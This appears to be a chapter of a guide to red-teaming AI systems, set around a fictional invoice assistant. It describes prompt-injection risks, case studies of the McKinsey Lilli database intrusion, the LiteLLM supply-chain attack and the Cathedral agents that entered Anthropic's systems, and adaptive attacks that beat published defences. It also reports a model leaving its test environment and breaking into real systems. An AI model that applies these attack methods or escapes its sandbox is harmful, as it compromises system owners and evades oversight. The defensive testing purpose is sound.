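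Microsoft's operations support this. In one, the team extracted private user data by combining several hand-written prompt injections with the system's ability to run code. In another, a model that usually refused illegal requests in typed text often complied when the request arrived in an image. A test limited to typed text would have missed this weakness, which matters for a system that receives scanned invoices from suppliers.

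A narrower scope can still be sensible if the company knows what it is giving up. *AI Red Teaming Design*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares the decision to a bank choosing between testing its building and testing whether its staff can be tricked. Lockpicks may be essential for the building test, but they could make the staff suspicious and spoil the other test. AI testers' assumptions and tools similarly limit what they can find.

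Planners should choose which attackers to simulate based on who can reach the system. The Japanese institute lists three places to attack from: the internet, the offices of the company or its contractors, and the data centre. The attacker might be an outsider, an employee, a developer or an administrator. For most products, input from outsiders should be tested first, because anyone can send it without breaking in. Insiders are fewer, but they have valid accounts and know where the valuable documents are.

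Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend trying simple techniques before mathematically optimised ones, because they found that the simple ones often worked just as well. Optimised attacks also take a lot of computing power and typically need full access to the model, which most commercial systems do not give.

### How much the testers should know

Tests, like attacks, can be black-box or white-box. A black-box test shows what an outside attacker could discover. In a white-box test, the testers have the design and can check many more of the defences, while in a grey-box test they have only part of it.

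For a short test, giving the testers more information is usually better value. A thief may have months to work out how the invoice assistant handles attachments, but paying testers to spend their first week working it out adds little security. A black-box test is easier to justify when the company wants to know whether its staff would notice somebody probing the system.

The company may not have a free choice. The Japanese institute points out that a commercial model basically allows only black-box testing, because the provider keeps the parameters and training data to itself. The company's own software can still be white-box, so most real tests are a mixture. The institute's list of what testers should collect includes:

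- diagrams of the system and its network, with the flow of information into and out of the model
- the system prompt, the existing filters and any limits on the number of queries
- the versions and permissions of plug-ins and libraries
- the sources of any fine-tuning data, and whether users' data goes into training
- the results of earlier tests

### A copy or the live system

Testing the live system gives the most faithful results, but the testers may slow the service, set off its defences or damage it. If the system learns from its users, malicious test inputs could also change its later behaviour. The Japanese institute advises agreeing beforehand how far the company could restore the system to its earlier state. Where live testing is too difficult, it suggests using a staging environment (a close copy for testing) or a development environment, but warns that results may differ.

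If an agent can send mail or move money, testers should by default attack a copy rather than the live system. The company can connect the copy's tools to a dummy bank and a mailbox that delivers nothing, so testers can carry an attack through to the end. A few harmless checks on the live system can then confirm that the copy had the same settings.

The plan should also state how much proof the company wants. The institute distinguishes between showing that an attack is possible, giving evidence of how likely it is to succeed, and carrying it out. Sometimes it is enough to show that the system contains a software version with a known flaw. A forged payment is probably worth demonstrating in full, at least on the copy, because managers may otherwise assume that the clerk would catch it.

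### When to stop

Testers need a rule for stopping in an emergency and another for finishing. The Japanese institute asks the team to agree on "stop/go" criteria, an estimate of the possible damage and a recovery procedure before testing starts.

The end of a test is harder to define. In practice the budget sets the limit, and the plan should state how much testing the budget covers. The institute advises deciding in advance what counts as a success and how many times to repeat each attack. For an attack that works one time in fifty, testers need about 150 independent attempts to have a 95% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.98^150 ≈ 0.95). A plan that allows five attempts per attack will miss most weaknesses of that kind.

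The schedule also has to leave time for repairs. A test that finishes the day before launch puts everyone under pressure to call the findings minor. The institute recommends that the final report include scenarios the team judged high-risk but declined to run, for example on legal or ethical grounds. Otherwise a reader could assume from their absence that they posed no problem.

### The Japanese and OWASP procedures compared

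The Japanese guide has 15 steps. The institute revised it in March 2025 after running trial tests on systems with retrieval. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), published on 20 October, has eight phases and covers agents as well as models and applications. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, described each phase when OWASP released a draft for comment in July.

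| Work | Japanese guide | OWASP manual |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing | Steps 1–5: approval, budget and contracts, plan, test environment, escalation | Planning |
| Studying the system and choosing attacks | Partly in step 3, then steps 6–7: risk scenarios and attack scenarios | Reconnaissance; attack surface mapping |
| Attacking | Steps 8–10: attacks, records and follow-up work | Exploitation; persistence |
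| Judging and reporting the results | Steps 11–13 | Impact assessment; reporting |
| Repairing | Steps 14–15: improvement plan and follow-up | Remediation |

In both procedures, testers agree on the scope before any attack and study the system before choosing attacks. Both call for records good enough to reproduce a finding, and both continue through repair. OWASP AI Exchange gives a similar order, from objectives and scope through threat modelling to attacks and risk assessment. An organisation would need a good reason to skip any of these stages.

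The differences are mostly in emphasis. The Japanese guide is stronger on administration, such as who approves the budget and what a contract should contain. Its testers get much of their information from the system's owner, whereas OWASP's testers, as NeuralTrust describes the reconnaissance work, gather intelligence about the target, for example by inferring a product's model family from how it refuses requests. OWASP also gives persistence its own phase, in which testers check whether an attack outlasts a conversation by corrupting an agent's memory or tools. I expect that phase to be hard to do without when testing an agent. A company could reasonably take its paperwork from the Japanese guide and its list of technical work from OWASP.

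The manual is separate from the older *Gen AI Red Teaming Guide* (OWASP, 2025), which came out in January 2025 and has checklists for evaluating the model, its implementation, the whole system and its behaviour in use.

One weakness of the Japanese order is that the team settles the type and scope of the test in step 3 but does not develop risk scenarios until step 6. The institute allows changes to the scope for individual scenarios, which helps, but by then the company may have signed a contract for the wrong test. Microsoft avoids this problem by starting from the impact. A one-hour discussion of the worst outcomes before step 2 would probably be enough.

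Microsoft's eight lessons are advice to use alongside a test procedure. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise testers to learn what the system can do and where people use it, and note that breaking it may not require advanced mathematics. They distinguish red teaming from safety benchmarking. They also say that automation helps testers cover more ground, but human judgement remains crucial. Harms such as offensive or illegal content are widespread and hard to measure. Language models worsen existing security risks and add new ones, and securing a system is never finished. These lessons are a company's account of its own practice, so they are based on long experience, not a controlled comparison.

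### Rules of engagement

Breaking into a computer system without permission is a crime in most countries, and an authorised test can look identical to a break-in. The rules of engagement are the written record of permission. They should list the systems to be tested, the testers, the dates and any prohibited methods, and someone with authority over those systems should sign the document.

**The provider's consent.** A company can give permission only for what it controls, and the invoice assistant's model runs on the provider's servers. The Japanese institute tells testers to comply with the terms of use of any such service. It also warns against flooding a commercial service with queries, or sending single queries that take a great deal of computing, because other customers share the service. If the terms forbid attempts to defeat the model's safeguards, the company should get the provider's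 written consent. It is also wise to use a separate account for the test, because the provider's staff may mistake the test for abuse, and suspending the account that the live product uses would take the product down.

**Other people's data.** The safest test data is invented. Where testers may come across real records, the rules should limit what they copy and set a date for deleting it. For outside testers, the Japanese institute recommends a contract that covers confidential information and required security measures, prohibits subcontracting and allows audits where necessary. It also suggests a clause on who bears the cost if something goes wrong. These rules and contracts don't give a company the right to attack its suppliers' computers, even if the assistant exchanges mail with them.

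The rules must include the names and telephone numbers of emergency contacts who can stop the test, restore the system and speak for the provider. The Japanese institute says that testers should report an urgent, critical weakness immediately, before they write the report. It also says the team should prepare for a real attack during the test, when staff might dismiss the warning signs as the testers' work.

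The institute also suggests asking for temporary changes to monitoring, including suppressed alerts, because a test can fill the logs with warnings. But suppressing alerts on a live system would also hide a real attacker. Labelling the testers' accounts and addresses, so that staff can filter their traffic, seems safer. If the company wants to know whether its staff would notice an attack, the alerts have to stay on and only a few people should know the dates.

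**Care for testers.** Microsoft's team tests for hate speech, violence, self-harm and child abuse content, which can mean spending days reading disturbing material. The rules should let testers stop or change tasks without giving a reason, limit their hours on such material, and provide access to counselling. They should also state what nobody may generate or keep. Making or possessing sexual images of children is a crime in many countries, and a testing contract does not by itself change that, so the company needs legal advice before anyone tests in that area. The invoice assistant's testers will mostly read forged invoices, but they may also find unpleasant material in a supplier's mailbox.

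### Who does the testing

**Internal teams** have the best access. They can read the code, ask the developers questions and return after every change. Their salaries are a permanent cost, but each extra test costs little. They are less independent, since they work for the company that wants to launch the product. The Japanese institute therefore wants the person who plans the attacks to be independent of the manager responsible for the system. At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks, and the product teams have the resources to fix them.

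**Hired firms** are less exposed to the product team's pressures, though the client still pays them and sets the scope, and they may want to be hired again. The contract determines their access. Cost depends largely on time. *Prove Your AI Can Withstand a Real Attack*, the testing firm Praetorian's description of its services, gives durations of two to four weeks and four to eight weeks. A firm that tests many companies' systems will have seen failures that an internal team has not, which is probably the best reason to hire one.

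**Outside research partners** may bring knowledge that neither of the others has. In *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, Siva Kumar (2026) of Microsoft's AI Red Team announced the External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA) on 27 July. The programme is based on the argument that many of the most serious failures take specialist, linguistic or regional knowledge to find, and that no single internal team has all of it. It funds 18 university labs on six continents and has a network of specialists who can join Microsoft's own tests.

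The gifts are unrestricted, so the labs owe Microsoft no particular results. This protects their independence, but it also means that a gift does not guarantee a test. The sums are modest. Pistorius (2026), in *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative*, reports $25,000 for a lab at the University of Washington, and NYU (2026) reports the same for its Alignment Research Group. If every lab received that much, the total was $450,000. The specialist network is closer to what most people would call outside testing, but Microsoft runs it and decides who takes part.

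Governments can also be partners. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026) describes the company's work with US government scientists on shared methods and datasets for adversarial tests. Very few companies can get that kind of partnership. A smaller company might ask a university group to examine a single hard question, such as how its assistant behaves in Vietnamese, and accept that the researchers will work slowly and want to publish.

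The natural choice for the company with the invoice assistant is a hired firm working with one of the company's own engineers. The company has too few AI products to keep a full-time testing team busy, and its main risk is theft, which testing firms understand well.

### Choosing a supplier

In February 2026, OWASP published criteria for judging firms and automated tools that offer AI red teaming. Many buyers cannot tell whether a supplier can test their system or will only run a packaged set of jailbreaks, according to Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder*.

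By these criteria, a good supplier runs attacks over several turns of conversation and can reproduce them. It designs tests for the client's system, finds problems that are not already on a public list, and has people check its most serious findings. Its reports connect each technical failure to a consequence for the business. Warning signs include stock jailbreaks presented as original work, promises of complete coverage, and tests that examine what an agent writes but never what it does with its tools.

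OWASP also wants buyers to ask for measures they can understand, such as the share of tool calls that were unsafe, and to distrust a severity score that the supplier cannot explain. Buyers should find out how long the supplier keeps their data, who can see it and whether it passes to another company's model. To test agents, a supplier needs a safe place to run destructive tool calls, and logs detailed enough to replay a multi-step attack.

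usd's *OWASP "Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0"* (2026), a review by a German testing firm, finds the criteria solid but too general. The firm objects to OWASP's division of products into "simple" systems, such as chatbots, and "advanced" ones, such as agents, because a chatbot may also hold sensitive data or trigger actions. It thinks that OWASP gives automated tools too much prominence and the surrounding websites, apps and permissions too little. usd sells tests by human experts, so the complaint about tools suits its business. The objection to the two categories is fair all the same. A buyer should describe what the product can read and do, and ask the supplier how it would test that.

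A buyer can quickly compare suppliers by asking each for an anonymised report from a test of a similar system. If the report contains only prompts and refusals, the supplier tested only the model and not the rest of the system.

### A threat model and scope for the invoice assistant

The example plan below is for the fictional invoice assistant, which the company intends to launch in two months. The assistant reads customers' mail as well as suppliers' and can send mail without approval, but a clerk must still approve each payment.

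| Item | Plan |
|---|---|
| Question | Can anyone use the assistant to redirect a payment or obtain confidential documents? |
| Harms, worst first | A payment to a thief; contracts or bank details sent outside; fraudulent mail from the company's address; a mailbox that stops working at the end of the month |
| Attacker 1: a stranger | Can send mail and attachments. Knows what is on the company's website. Wants money. |
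| Attacker 2: a dishonest supplier, or a thief using a supplier's mailbox | Can send mail that staff expect, over several months. Knows the company's invoices and procedures. Wants money or competitors' prices. |
| Attacker 3: an employee outside the accounts department | Can question the assistant and edit some shared documents. Knows how the company works. Wants documents that are off limits. |
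| In scope | Mail intake, standing instructions, document search and its access rules, supplier notes, all tools and their permissions, the clerk's approval screen |
| Out of scope | The provider's servers, the bank, suppliers' and customers' computers, flooding the service, poisoning of the provider's training data |
| Testers' knowledge | Full design documents and a test account for each role; black-box access to the model |
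| Environment | A copy with the live model version and settings, invented suppliers, a dummy bank and a mailbox that delivers nothing; then three harmless checks on the live system, once it is running |
| Success | A draft payment shows the testers' account number, or a marked sentence from a restricted document appears in outgoing mail |
| Repetition | Up to 150 attempts for each attack that could cause one of the two worst harms; 20 for the rest |
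| Emergency stop | Mail reaches a real outsider, real personal data appears, a live service slows down, or staff suspect a real attack |
| End | After 15 working days, or sooner if the testers have run every scenario |
| Authority | The finance director and the head of security sign. Either can stop the test, as can the engineer on duty. The provider has consented in writing. |

The second attacker deserves the most testing time. A stranger's invoice may fail because the company has no matching purchase order, but a real supplier's invoice will match one, and a clerk who has paid that supplier for years has little reason to look closely. The clerk's screen is therefore in scope too. If it shows the supplier's name but not the changed account number, human approval gives much less protection than the company thinks.

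The plan states which risks it accepts. Nobody will test whether the provider's model contains a backdoor, because the company has no access to the training data and could do little with the answer. The test copy also lacks years of real correspondence, so its document search may return cleaner results than the live system's. If the budget shrinks, the company should drop the third attacker, an employee who misuses the assistant, before it cuts the repetitions, because the logs would at least identify that employee.

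## Testing the software around the model

Most of the invoice assistant is ordinary business software: a mail intake, a database, a search index, a web page for the clerk and functions that connect to the accounts. A penetration test covers these parts much as it would for any web application. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that testers who ignore databases, input filters and cloud resources will probably miss important weaknesses.

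### What the testers check

| Part | What the testers try | Sound result | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login and access control | Every point where the software accepts requests, first as a stranger and then under each role | The software refuses whatever the role does not allow, including requests that no menu offers | A function answers a stranger, or one user can open another's records |
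| Databases | Unexpected text in every part of a request, including the names of fields | The database never treats the text as a command, and the application's account can change only what it needs to | Error messages that reveal the database's structure; results that change when they should not |
| Stored credentials | A search for keys and passwords in code, settings, logs, prompts and documents | Each key sits in a protected store, opens one service and stops working once staff replace it | A key in a log or prompt; one key that opens everything |
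| Connections to tools | Calls sent straight to each tool, without the model | The tool itself checks the user's rights and the values it receives | The tool obeys any caller |
| Code that the model runs | Harmless programs that try to reach the network, the host machine and other users' sessions | Every attempt fails, and the logs record it | Traffic gets out, or another session's files appear |
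| Model-serving software (the program that loads a model and answers requests) | Management pages, software versions, limits on use, separation between customers | Only named administrators can reach the controls, and no customer's text reaches another | A stranger can replace or stop a model |
| Packages and model files | A comparison of everything installed with the publishers' records | Fixed versions with matching fingerprints, and model files that hold only data | A version nobody chose; a file nobody can trace |

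A refusal is good evidence only if a legitimate request succeeds at the same point, because otherwise a service that is down will pass the test.

Some of these checks matter more because of the model. A password in the system prompt, for example, is available to anyone who can get the model to repeat it. Model files also need care because some formats can carry program code as well as parameters, and the code runs when somebody loads the file.

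Isolation is easy to get wrong, even for specialists. Sophos' *When AI doesn't know the target is real* reports that in July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found three in which its model Claude had left a test environment and broken into a real organisation's systems. Testers should therefore try to get out of the test environment themselves and not rely on a diagram that shows it is isolated.

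The company with the invoice assistant cannot test the model-serving software because the provider runs it. The company can ask the provider for a summary of a recent independent test, and it can test its own side of the connection, including by checking who can read the API key its model use is billed to.

### Permission checks in retrieval and tools

Suppose the invoice assistant's search function runs under a single account that can read every contract, which is often the easiest way to build it. A warehouse employee asks the assistant what a certain supplier charges. The request reaches the database from the assistant's account, which is allowed to read the contract, so the database returns it. The only remaining barrier is an instruction in the system prompt not to discuss contracts with warehouse staff.

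The model's refusal is a weak barrier when an employee asks for the price in a contract they may not open, because even a model that rarely lapses will probably reveal it to someone who keeps rewording the request. If the search returns only documents that the employee may open, the model never receives the contract and can't reveal the price, however the request is worded.

Ordinary software has to establish who is making a request. It should take the user's identity from the login and attach it to every search and tool call, in a place the model cannot change. The model can choose the search words, but it must not be able to choose whose permissions apply. Testers can check this by sending a tool call that names a different user. The tool should ignore the name or refuse the call.

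Even with a correct filter, outdated permissions or stored copies can expose restricted text. Many search indexes keep their own record of who may read each document, and that record may be hours or days out of date. A summary of a restricted contract may also remain in the assistant's memory or in a cache of earlier answers, without the original's restrictions. The testers of the invoice assistant could put a marked sentence in a contract, let an authorised clerk ask about it, withdraw the clerk's access, and then have the clerk ask again to check that the assistant no longer returns the sentence.

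Suppliers are harder to identify because they email their questions to the assistant instead of logging in, and a sender's address can be forged. The software should verify the sender as far as email allows, look up the supplier's number and limit the search to that supplier's documents. An attacker who has taken over a real supplier's mailbox will still get through, but will see only that supplier's invoices and not a competitor's prices.

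The same principle applies to payments. If the payment tool accepts a bank account number from the model, an attacker can use a planted instruction to supply their own. A safer tool accepts only a supplier number and an amount, and looks up the account in the company's records. Changing those records should be a separate job that the assistant has no tool for. Testers can call the payment tool directly with an account number they choose and check that it doesn't appear in the draft payment.

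Permission checks do not prevent prompt injection, but they limit the loss to whatever the assistant's user could reach. If an accounts clerk is allowed to read every contract, an instruction hidden in an invoice will work with the same rights while the clerk is using the assistant. When the assistant processes incoming mail by itself, the software should give it only the sender's rights, which are much smaller than the clerk's.

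### McKinsey's Lilli

Lilli is the internal AI platform of the consulting firm McKinsey, whose roughly 43,000 employees use it to chat, analyse documents and search the firm's research. On 28 February 2026, an autonomous agent built by CodeWall, a security-testing startup, gained read and write access to Lilli's production database within two hours. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* says that the agent had no credentials and no human guiding it.

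The main flaw was SQL injection, an old problem in which a database runs text from a visitor as a command. Lilli's developers had protected the values in each request but not the names of the fields that held them. Other ordinary failures made this worse. Documentation for the software's interface was public, and 22 of its more than 200 endpoints (points that accept requests) required no login. The agent could also read individual employees' search histories because the software didn't check whether the caller was allowed to see them, a flaw known as broken object-level authorisation.

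CodeWall says the following was within reach:

- 46.5 million chat messages, stored as plain text
- 57,000 user accounts
- the names of 728,000 files
- 3.68 million passages of research that Lilli retrieved for its answers
- 95 sets of system prompts and model settings

CodeWall had a product to sell, and D'Angelo points out in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure* that the public record does not independently prove every count. The largest figure is at least the right order of magnitude. McKinsey has said Lilli handles more than 500,000 prompts a month. At that rate, two and a half years of use would produce about 15 million prompts and as many replies, together roughly two-thirds of CodeWall's total. Increased use or automatic messages could account for the rest.

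McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) says the company fixed the problem within hours, and that an investigation with an outside forensics firm found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data or confidential client information. SmarterX, an AI education company, adds that the files themselves were stored separately from the database.

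The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because CodeWall lists what its agent could have read, while McKinsey describes what its investigators think somebody did read. CodeWall says it looked at no more than it needed to confirm the flaws. But its agent retrieved some live data, including an employee's identifier, so McKinsey's statement holds only for client information. The more thoroughly Lilli had logged its database queries, the more reassuring "no evidence" is.

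This case matters for AI systems because the database open to write access also held Lilli's system prompts. Somebody with that access could have changed how Lilli answered tens of thousands of consultants, removed its restrictions or made it slip confidential text into its replies, all without touching the program code. D'Angelo, a co-founder of the AI-testing company Promptfoo, concludes that the way in was ordinary and that the AI-specific part was how far the damage could spread.

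A database can record every change, so CodeWall's claim that a modified prompt leaves no log trail is true only where the owner has not turned such records on. To check, testers can change a harmless word in the test copy's standing instructions and see whether anyone notices. A better design would remove the problem by having the invoice assistant load its instructions from a reviewed release that its database account cannot alter.

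According to CodeWall, Lilli had been running for over two years without McKinsey's own scanners finding the flaw, and a widely used free scanner also missed it. A clean scan should therefore count as a first step, and someone still has to examine how the software builds its database queries. D'Angelo's audit list includes how queries are built, endpoints that bypass the normal login, and prompts or retrieval rules stored as editable database records.

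McKinsey reacted quickly after CodeWall reported the flaws on 1 March. By the end of the next day, it had closed the unprotected endpoints, blocked the public documentation and taken a development environment offline. CodeWall published its findings on 9 March.

### A poisoned release of LiteLLM

Few companies could name all the software they run, because each package depends on others. The LiteLLM package lets developers send requests to many language models through one interface. *Malicious LiteLLM versions linked to TeamPCP supply chain attack* (Paganini, 2026) reports that LiteLLM is downloaded over 95 million times a month.

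On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software. According to LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates*, the first appeared at 10:39 UTC, and both were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. Paganini attributes the attack to a group called TeamPCP. The malicious code collected login keys, cloud credentials, cryptocurrency wallets and settings files, which often contain passwords. It also included tools for spreading to other machines and a lasting back door.

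The target was well chosen because a program that passes requests to several AI providers usually needs a key for each. A single infected machine may therefore give a thief access to all of the company's model accounts.

LiteLLM's maintainers believe the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner the project used in its release process. METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*, a notice from a Turkish university, repeats their summary. It says customers who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image (a ready-made package of the program and everything it needs) were unaffected, because the image set its components to specific versions. The maintainers checked the last 20 versions and found no sign of compromise, and an outside firm, Veria Labs, reviewed that work.

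It is harder to say how many people installed the bad versions. If 95 million monthly downloads were spread evenly, about 88,000 would fall within any 40 minutes. The number of infected machines was probably much lower, since many installations use a fixed older version and automated systems download the same package repeatedly. But anyone who ran a bad version had to assume that the thief had every key on that machine and would still have them after the package was removed.

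After the attack, the maintainers rebuilt their release process with isolated environments. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) lists fingerprints for the versions they had audited. The fingerprint on PyPI would have matched the malicious file, so fingerprints protect a company only if it has already recorded the fingerprint of a version it trusts and rejects any file that doesn't match.

Waiting a week before adopting new releases is another simple defence. It would have kept out both bad versions, but it also delays urgent security fixes unless the company makes exceptions for them. Testers can ask an engineer to rebuild the invoice assistant from scratch on two different days and compare the lists of installed software. If the lists differ and nobody approved the change, outside developers are deciding what software the company runs.

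### Cathedral and Anthropic

On 26 October 2026, the security startup Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's internal business systems. Four former staff members of the US Department of Government Efficiency had founded the company a few months earlier. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents got in through other companies' software, which Anthropic used for administration, sales, human resources and IT. They did not attack Claude. The software suppliers and the specific flaws are not public.

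Most of what is known comes from a draft Cathedral report that the *Washington Post* saw and from Anthropic's replies to journalists. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute.

| Point | Cathedral | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken | Under 12 hours to find ways to sensitive information | Several days of failed attempts on Anthropic's own software came first |
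| What the agents reached | Salaries and job offers, meeting transcripts, Slack messages | A "limited set" of sales, HR and IT systems, including business contact details and some basic account records |
| Conduct | Kept access to data to the minimum | Broke the rules of the testing programme by not disclosing all of its activity |
| Importance | A warning to every company in America | Cathedral overstated the risk to national security |

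Anthropic says the agents did not reach users' conversations with Claude, its source code or its model weights (the trained parameters). It also has no evidence that anyone else exploited the flaws.

Both sides may be right about the facts on severity, since a "limited set" of systems can still hold everybody's salary. Losing model weights would be far worse for an AI developer than losing sales contacts, but that may not reassure staff whose pay a stranger has read. The 12-hour figure depends on when the count starts, and it is probably a poor guide to how long another attacker would need.

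Anthropic had "flagged some of Cathedral's activity" before Cathedral reported it, and cut off access the same day, according to a spokesperson quoted from the *Post* in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026). "Some" implies that other activity went unnoticed. Testers should record the time of each action so that the client can later compare their record with its alerts and see what it missed.

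Outsiders cannot settle the argument about the rules without Cathedral's complete test log. Anthropic runs a standing programme that invites researchers to look for flaws and rewards those who find them, so nobody had to negotiate rules of engagement for this test. CodeWall relied on something similar. It says its agent suggested McKinsey as a target, citing the firm's public disclosure policy. Standing invitations like these need explicit rules on automated agents, how much data a tester may open to demonstrate a flaw, and software that belongs to somebody else.

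The invoice assistant is exposed in the same way through the company's mail service and accounting package. Both are probably outside the scope of the test, but the testers can still check what each supplier's software can reach, and whether an intruder in the accounting package could change the bank details that the payment tool looks up. If so, the safer payment tool's protection depends on the security of the accounting package.

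### Are ordinary flaws as important as new ones?

In all three cases, the attacker or tester got in through conventional software without having to trick a model. D'Angelo expects more AI incidents to start as familiar software bugs and end as changes in a model's behaviour. Rajat Rai, a security director at the Indian sports platform Dream11, says much the same about McKinsey in a comment that The Stack published, but he thinks traditional security work overlooks the kind of risk that the writable prompts posed. Few of the incidents in OWASP's records involved prompt injection, which also fits this view.

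Three cases are too few to show how common each kind of flaw is, though, and the way they came to light favours ordinary flaws. CodeWall and Cathedral both sell agents that break into systems, and they published their successes. A stolen database or a malicious package also leaves evidence that investigators know how to interpret, whereas when a model follows a planted instruction, the only evidence may be a plausible answer.

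The cases also differ in how specific they are to AI systems. Lilli is the strongest example, because a database flaw gave control over the model's instructions. LiteLLM is a component of AI systems, but the theft of keys would have worked much the same way in any popular package. The Anthropic intrusion is the least specific, because it happened through business software that a bank or hospital might also use, and by Anthropic's account the company's own software had withstood attack for several days.

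This evidence is enough to reject a test that covers only the model, but not to show that the two kinds of flaw deserve equal time. The better reason to test the surrounding software early is that its flaws are often easier to find, and a developer can usually fix them properly. Of the 15 working days for the invoice assistant, testers could reasonably spend the first four or five on logins, permissions and tools. If they find that the payment tool accepts any account number, they know which action to aim for when they start attacking the model, and the developers can begin repairing the tool the same day.

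## Testing how models and agents behave under attack

After checking the hypothetical invoice assistant's logins and tools, the testers know which tool calls would cost the company money. They still have to attack the model to find out whether text from an outsider can get it to make those calls.

### Three ways to look for failures

Testers can replay a fixed set of known attacks (a static test set), ask skilled people to explore the system, or use automated red teaming, in which software searches for attacks. The software, often another language model, generates an attack, checks the target's response and tries again.

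| Method | What it finds | What it tends to miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static test set | Known attacks that still work; old weaknesses that a change has brought back | New attacks, and anything specific to the product | A few hours of computing, and upkeep of the collection |
| Skilled people | New kinds of attack, and failures that depend on knowing the business | Rare failures that take hundreds of tries to show | Days or weeks of expert time |
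| Search software | Many variations on an attack, and how often each works | Ideas that the attacking model lacks or refuses to write | Model usage, and the work of building a reliable scorer |

A static test set is useful only if it fits the product. Srivastava and colleagues argue that anyone testing a banking chatbot needs attacks about banking. They also describe JailBench, a Chinese-language collection that exposed deep weaknesses English-centred collections had missed. For the same reason, the company would learn very little about forged invoices from a collection of requests for bomb-making instructions.

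The number of queries that automated search needs varies widely. One well-known mathematical method sends about 256,000 queries to optimise a string of 20 tokens, while some newer search software typically succeeds with fewer than 100. Microsoft's red team has moved from fully manual testing to manual testing with automated support, and Bullwinkel and colleagues say that testing at scale also lets the team estimate how likely a failure is. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that automation should make testers more skilled and not just faster, and notes that much of the testing work falls to contractors, crowdworkers and unpaid volunteers.

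### Adaptive attacks on 12 published defences

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence against relying on static tests. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, usually after testing against a fixed set of attacks or a general-purpose attack program with a small computing budget. The team used adaptive attacks, which the attacker adjusts to the particular defence, and beat most of the 12 more than 90% of the time.

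The team tested four kinds of defence. Some reworded the prompt to keep the model on its task, some trained the model on examples of known attacks, some filtered the model's inputs or outputs, and some ran a hidden check that the attacker was not supposed to know about. For each defence, the team chose the attack it thought most likely to work from four families: mathematical optimisation, reinforcement learning (in which software learns from the scores its attempts receive), search, and human attackers. More than 500 people took part in the human attacks, which were run as an online competition with prizes. The team checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure they had not merely fooled the scoring program.

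Static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, two of the prompt-rewording defences. The adaptive search raised the rate above 95% for both, and from 2% to 96% for MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist planted instructions. Three of the four filters failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth, PIGuard, failed 71%. MELON, a hidden check, failed against 76% of attacks from software that had no information about it and 95% once the attacker knew the design, so keeping the design secret helped a little.

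When OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini had no added defence, a standard static attack never succeeded against it, but the search software succeeded in 75% of scenarios. A company that ran only the static attack might have decided that the model needed no further protection.

These figures cannot be used to rank the defences, because the team tested them on different benchmarks. The team also left out agents that fix their plan before reading any outside text, because its attacks would have failed in most of the chosen scenarios. Such agents can do fewer kinds of work, but leaving them out means the study does not show that every protection fails. Its results do show that a low score on a static test is weak evidence of security, even when it comes from the people who know the defence best.

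### People compared with software

Nasr and colleagues compared people with the search software on 29 scenarios. In every scenario, at least one participant succeeded, while the software succeeded in 69% of them. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) seems to contradict this. It found that automated approaches had higher success rates on most challenges, especially those that involved systematic exploration or pattern matching. Manual approaches sometimes did better on challenges that needed creative reasoning.

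Much of the disagreement probably comes from how success was counted in the two papers. Nasr and colleagues treated the whole crowd as a single attacker, while the software ran only once on each scenario. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the software. Most individual submissions failed too. With MELON in place, no more than 2.4% of submissions worked against any one of the six models, yet the crowd produced 69 successful injections.

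A company that hires one good tester should therefore expect results closer to the software's than to the crowd's. The competition's top seven prizes totaled $14,600, which is cheap for the time of several hundred people, but few companies could attract that many people to attack an invoice assistant.

### Do well-resourced attackers overstate the risk?

Most criminals do not attack like this. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power. When they attacked the filters, they also gave the search software each filter's confidence score, which a thief who emails an invoice would not see. Google's search of the public web, described earlier, found few advanced attacks. On this view, a 95% success rate is weak evidence of the risk an accounts department faces in an ordinary week.

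Nasr and colleagues reply that they were testing whether a defence is effective, not how hard it is to break. Security researchers have long assumed that the attacker knows the design and has enough computing power, so that a defence does not pass a test only because the attacker was weak. Nasr and colleagues accept that a defence can rely on the amount of computation needed to break it, as encryption does, if that amount is more than current technology can deliver. But they would not call a defence secure if a cluster of rented processors could beat it in a day. They also grant that filters are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

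A successful search for attacks is good evidence against a claim that a published defence is robust, but it doesn't show how likely an attack on the company is this year. The number of queries needed is more helpful for judging that. Where the search succeeded, the median ranged from 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and the defence, which a patient thief could easily manage. Feedback is harder to get, but a thief could rent the same model, build a rough copy of the company's assistant and practise on it in private.

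The success rate of static attacks is a reasonable guide to the risk from opportunists who copy known attacks. For a product that drafts payments, the success rate of adaptive attacks matters more, because a thief may find a single success worth weeks of work.

### How much attackers learn from failed attempts

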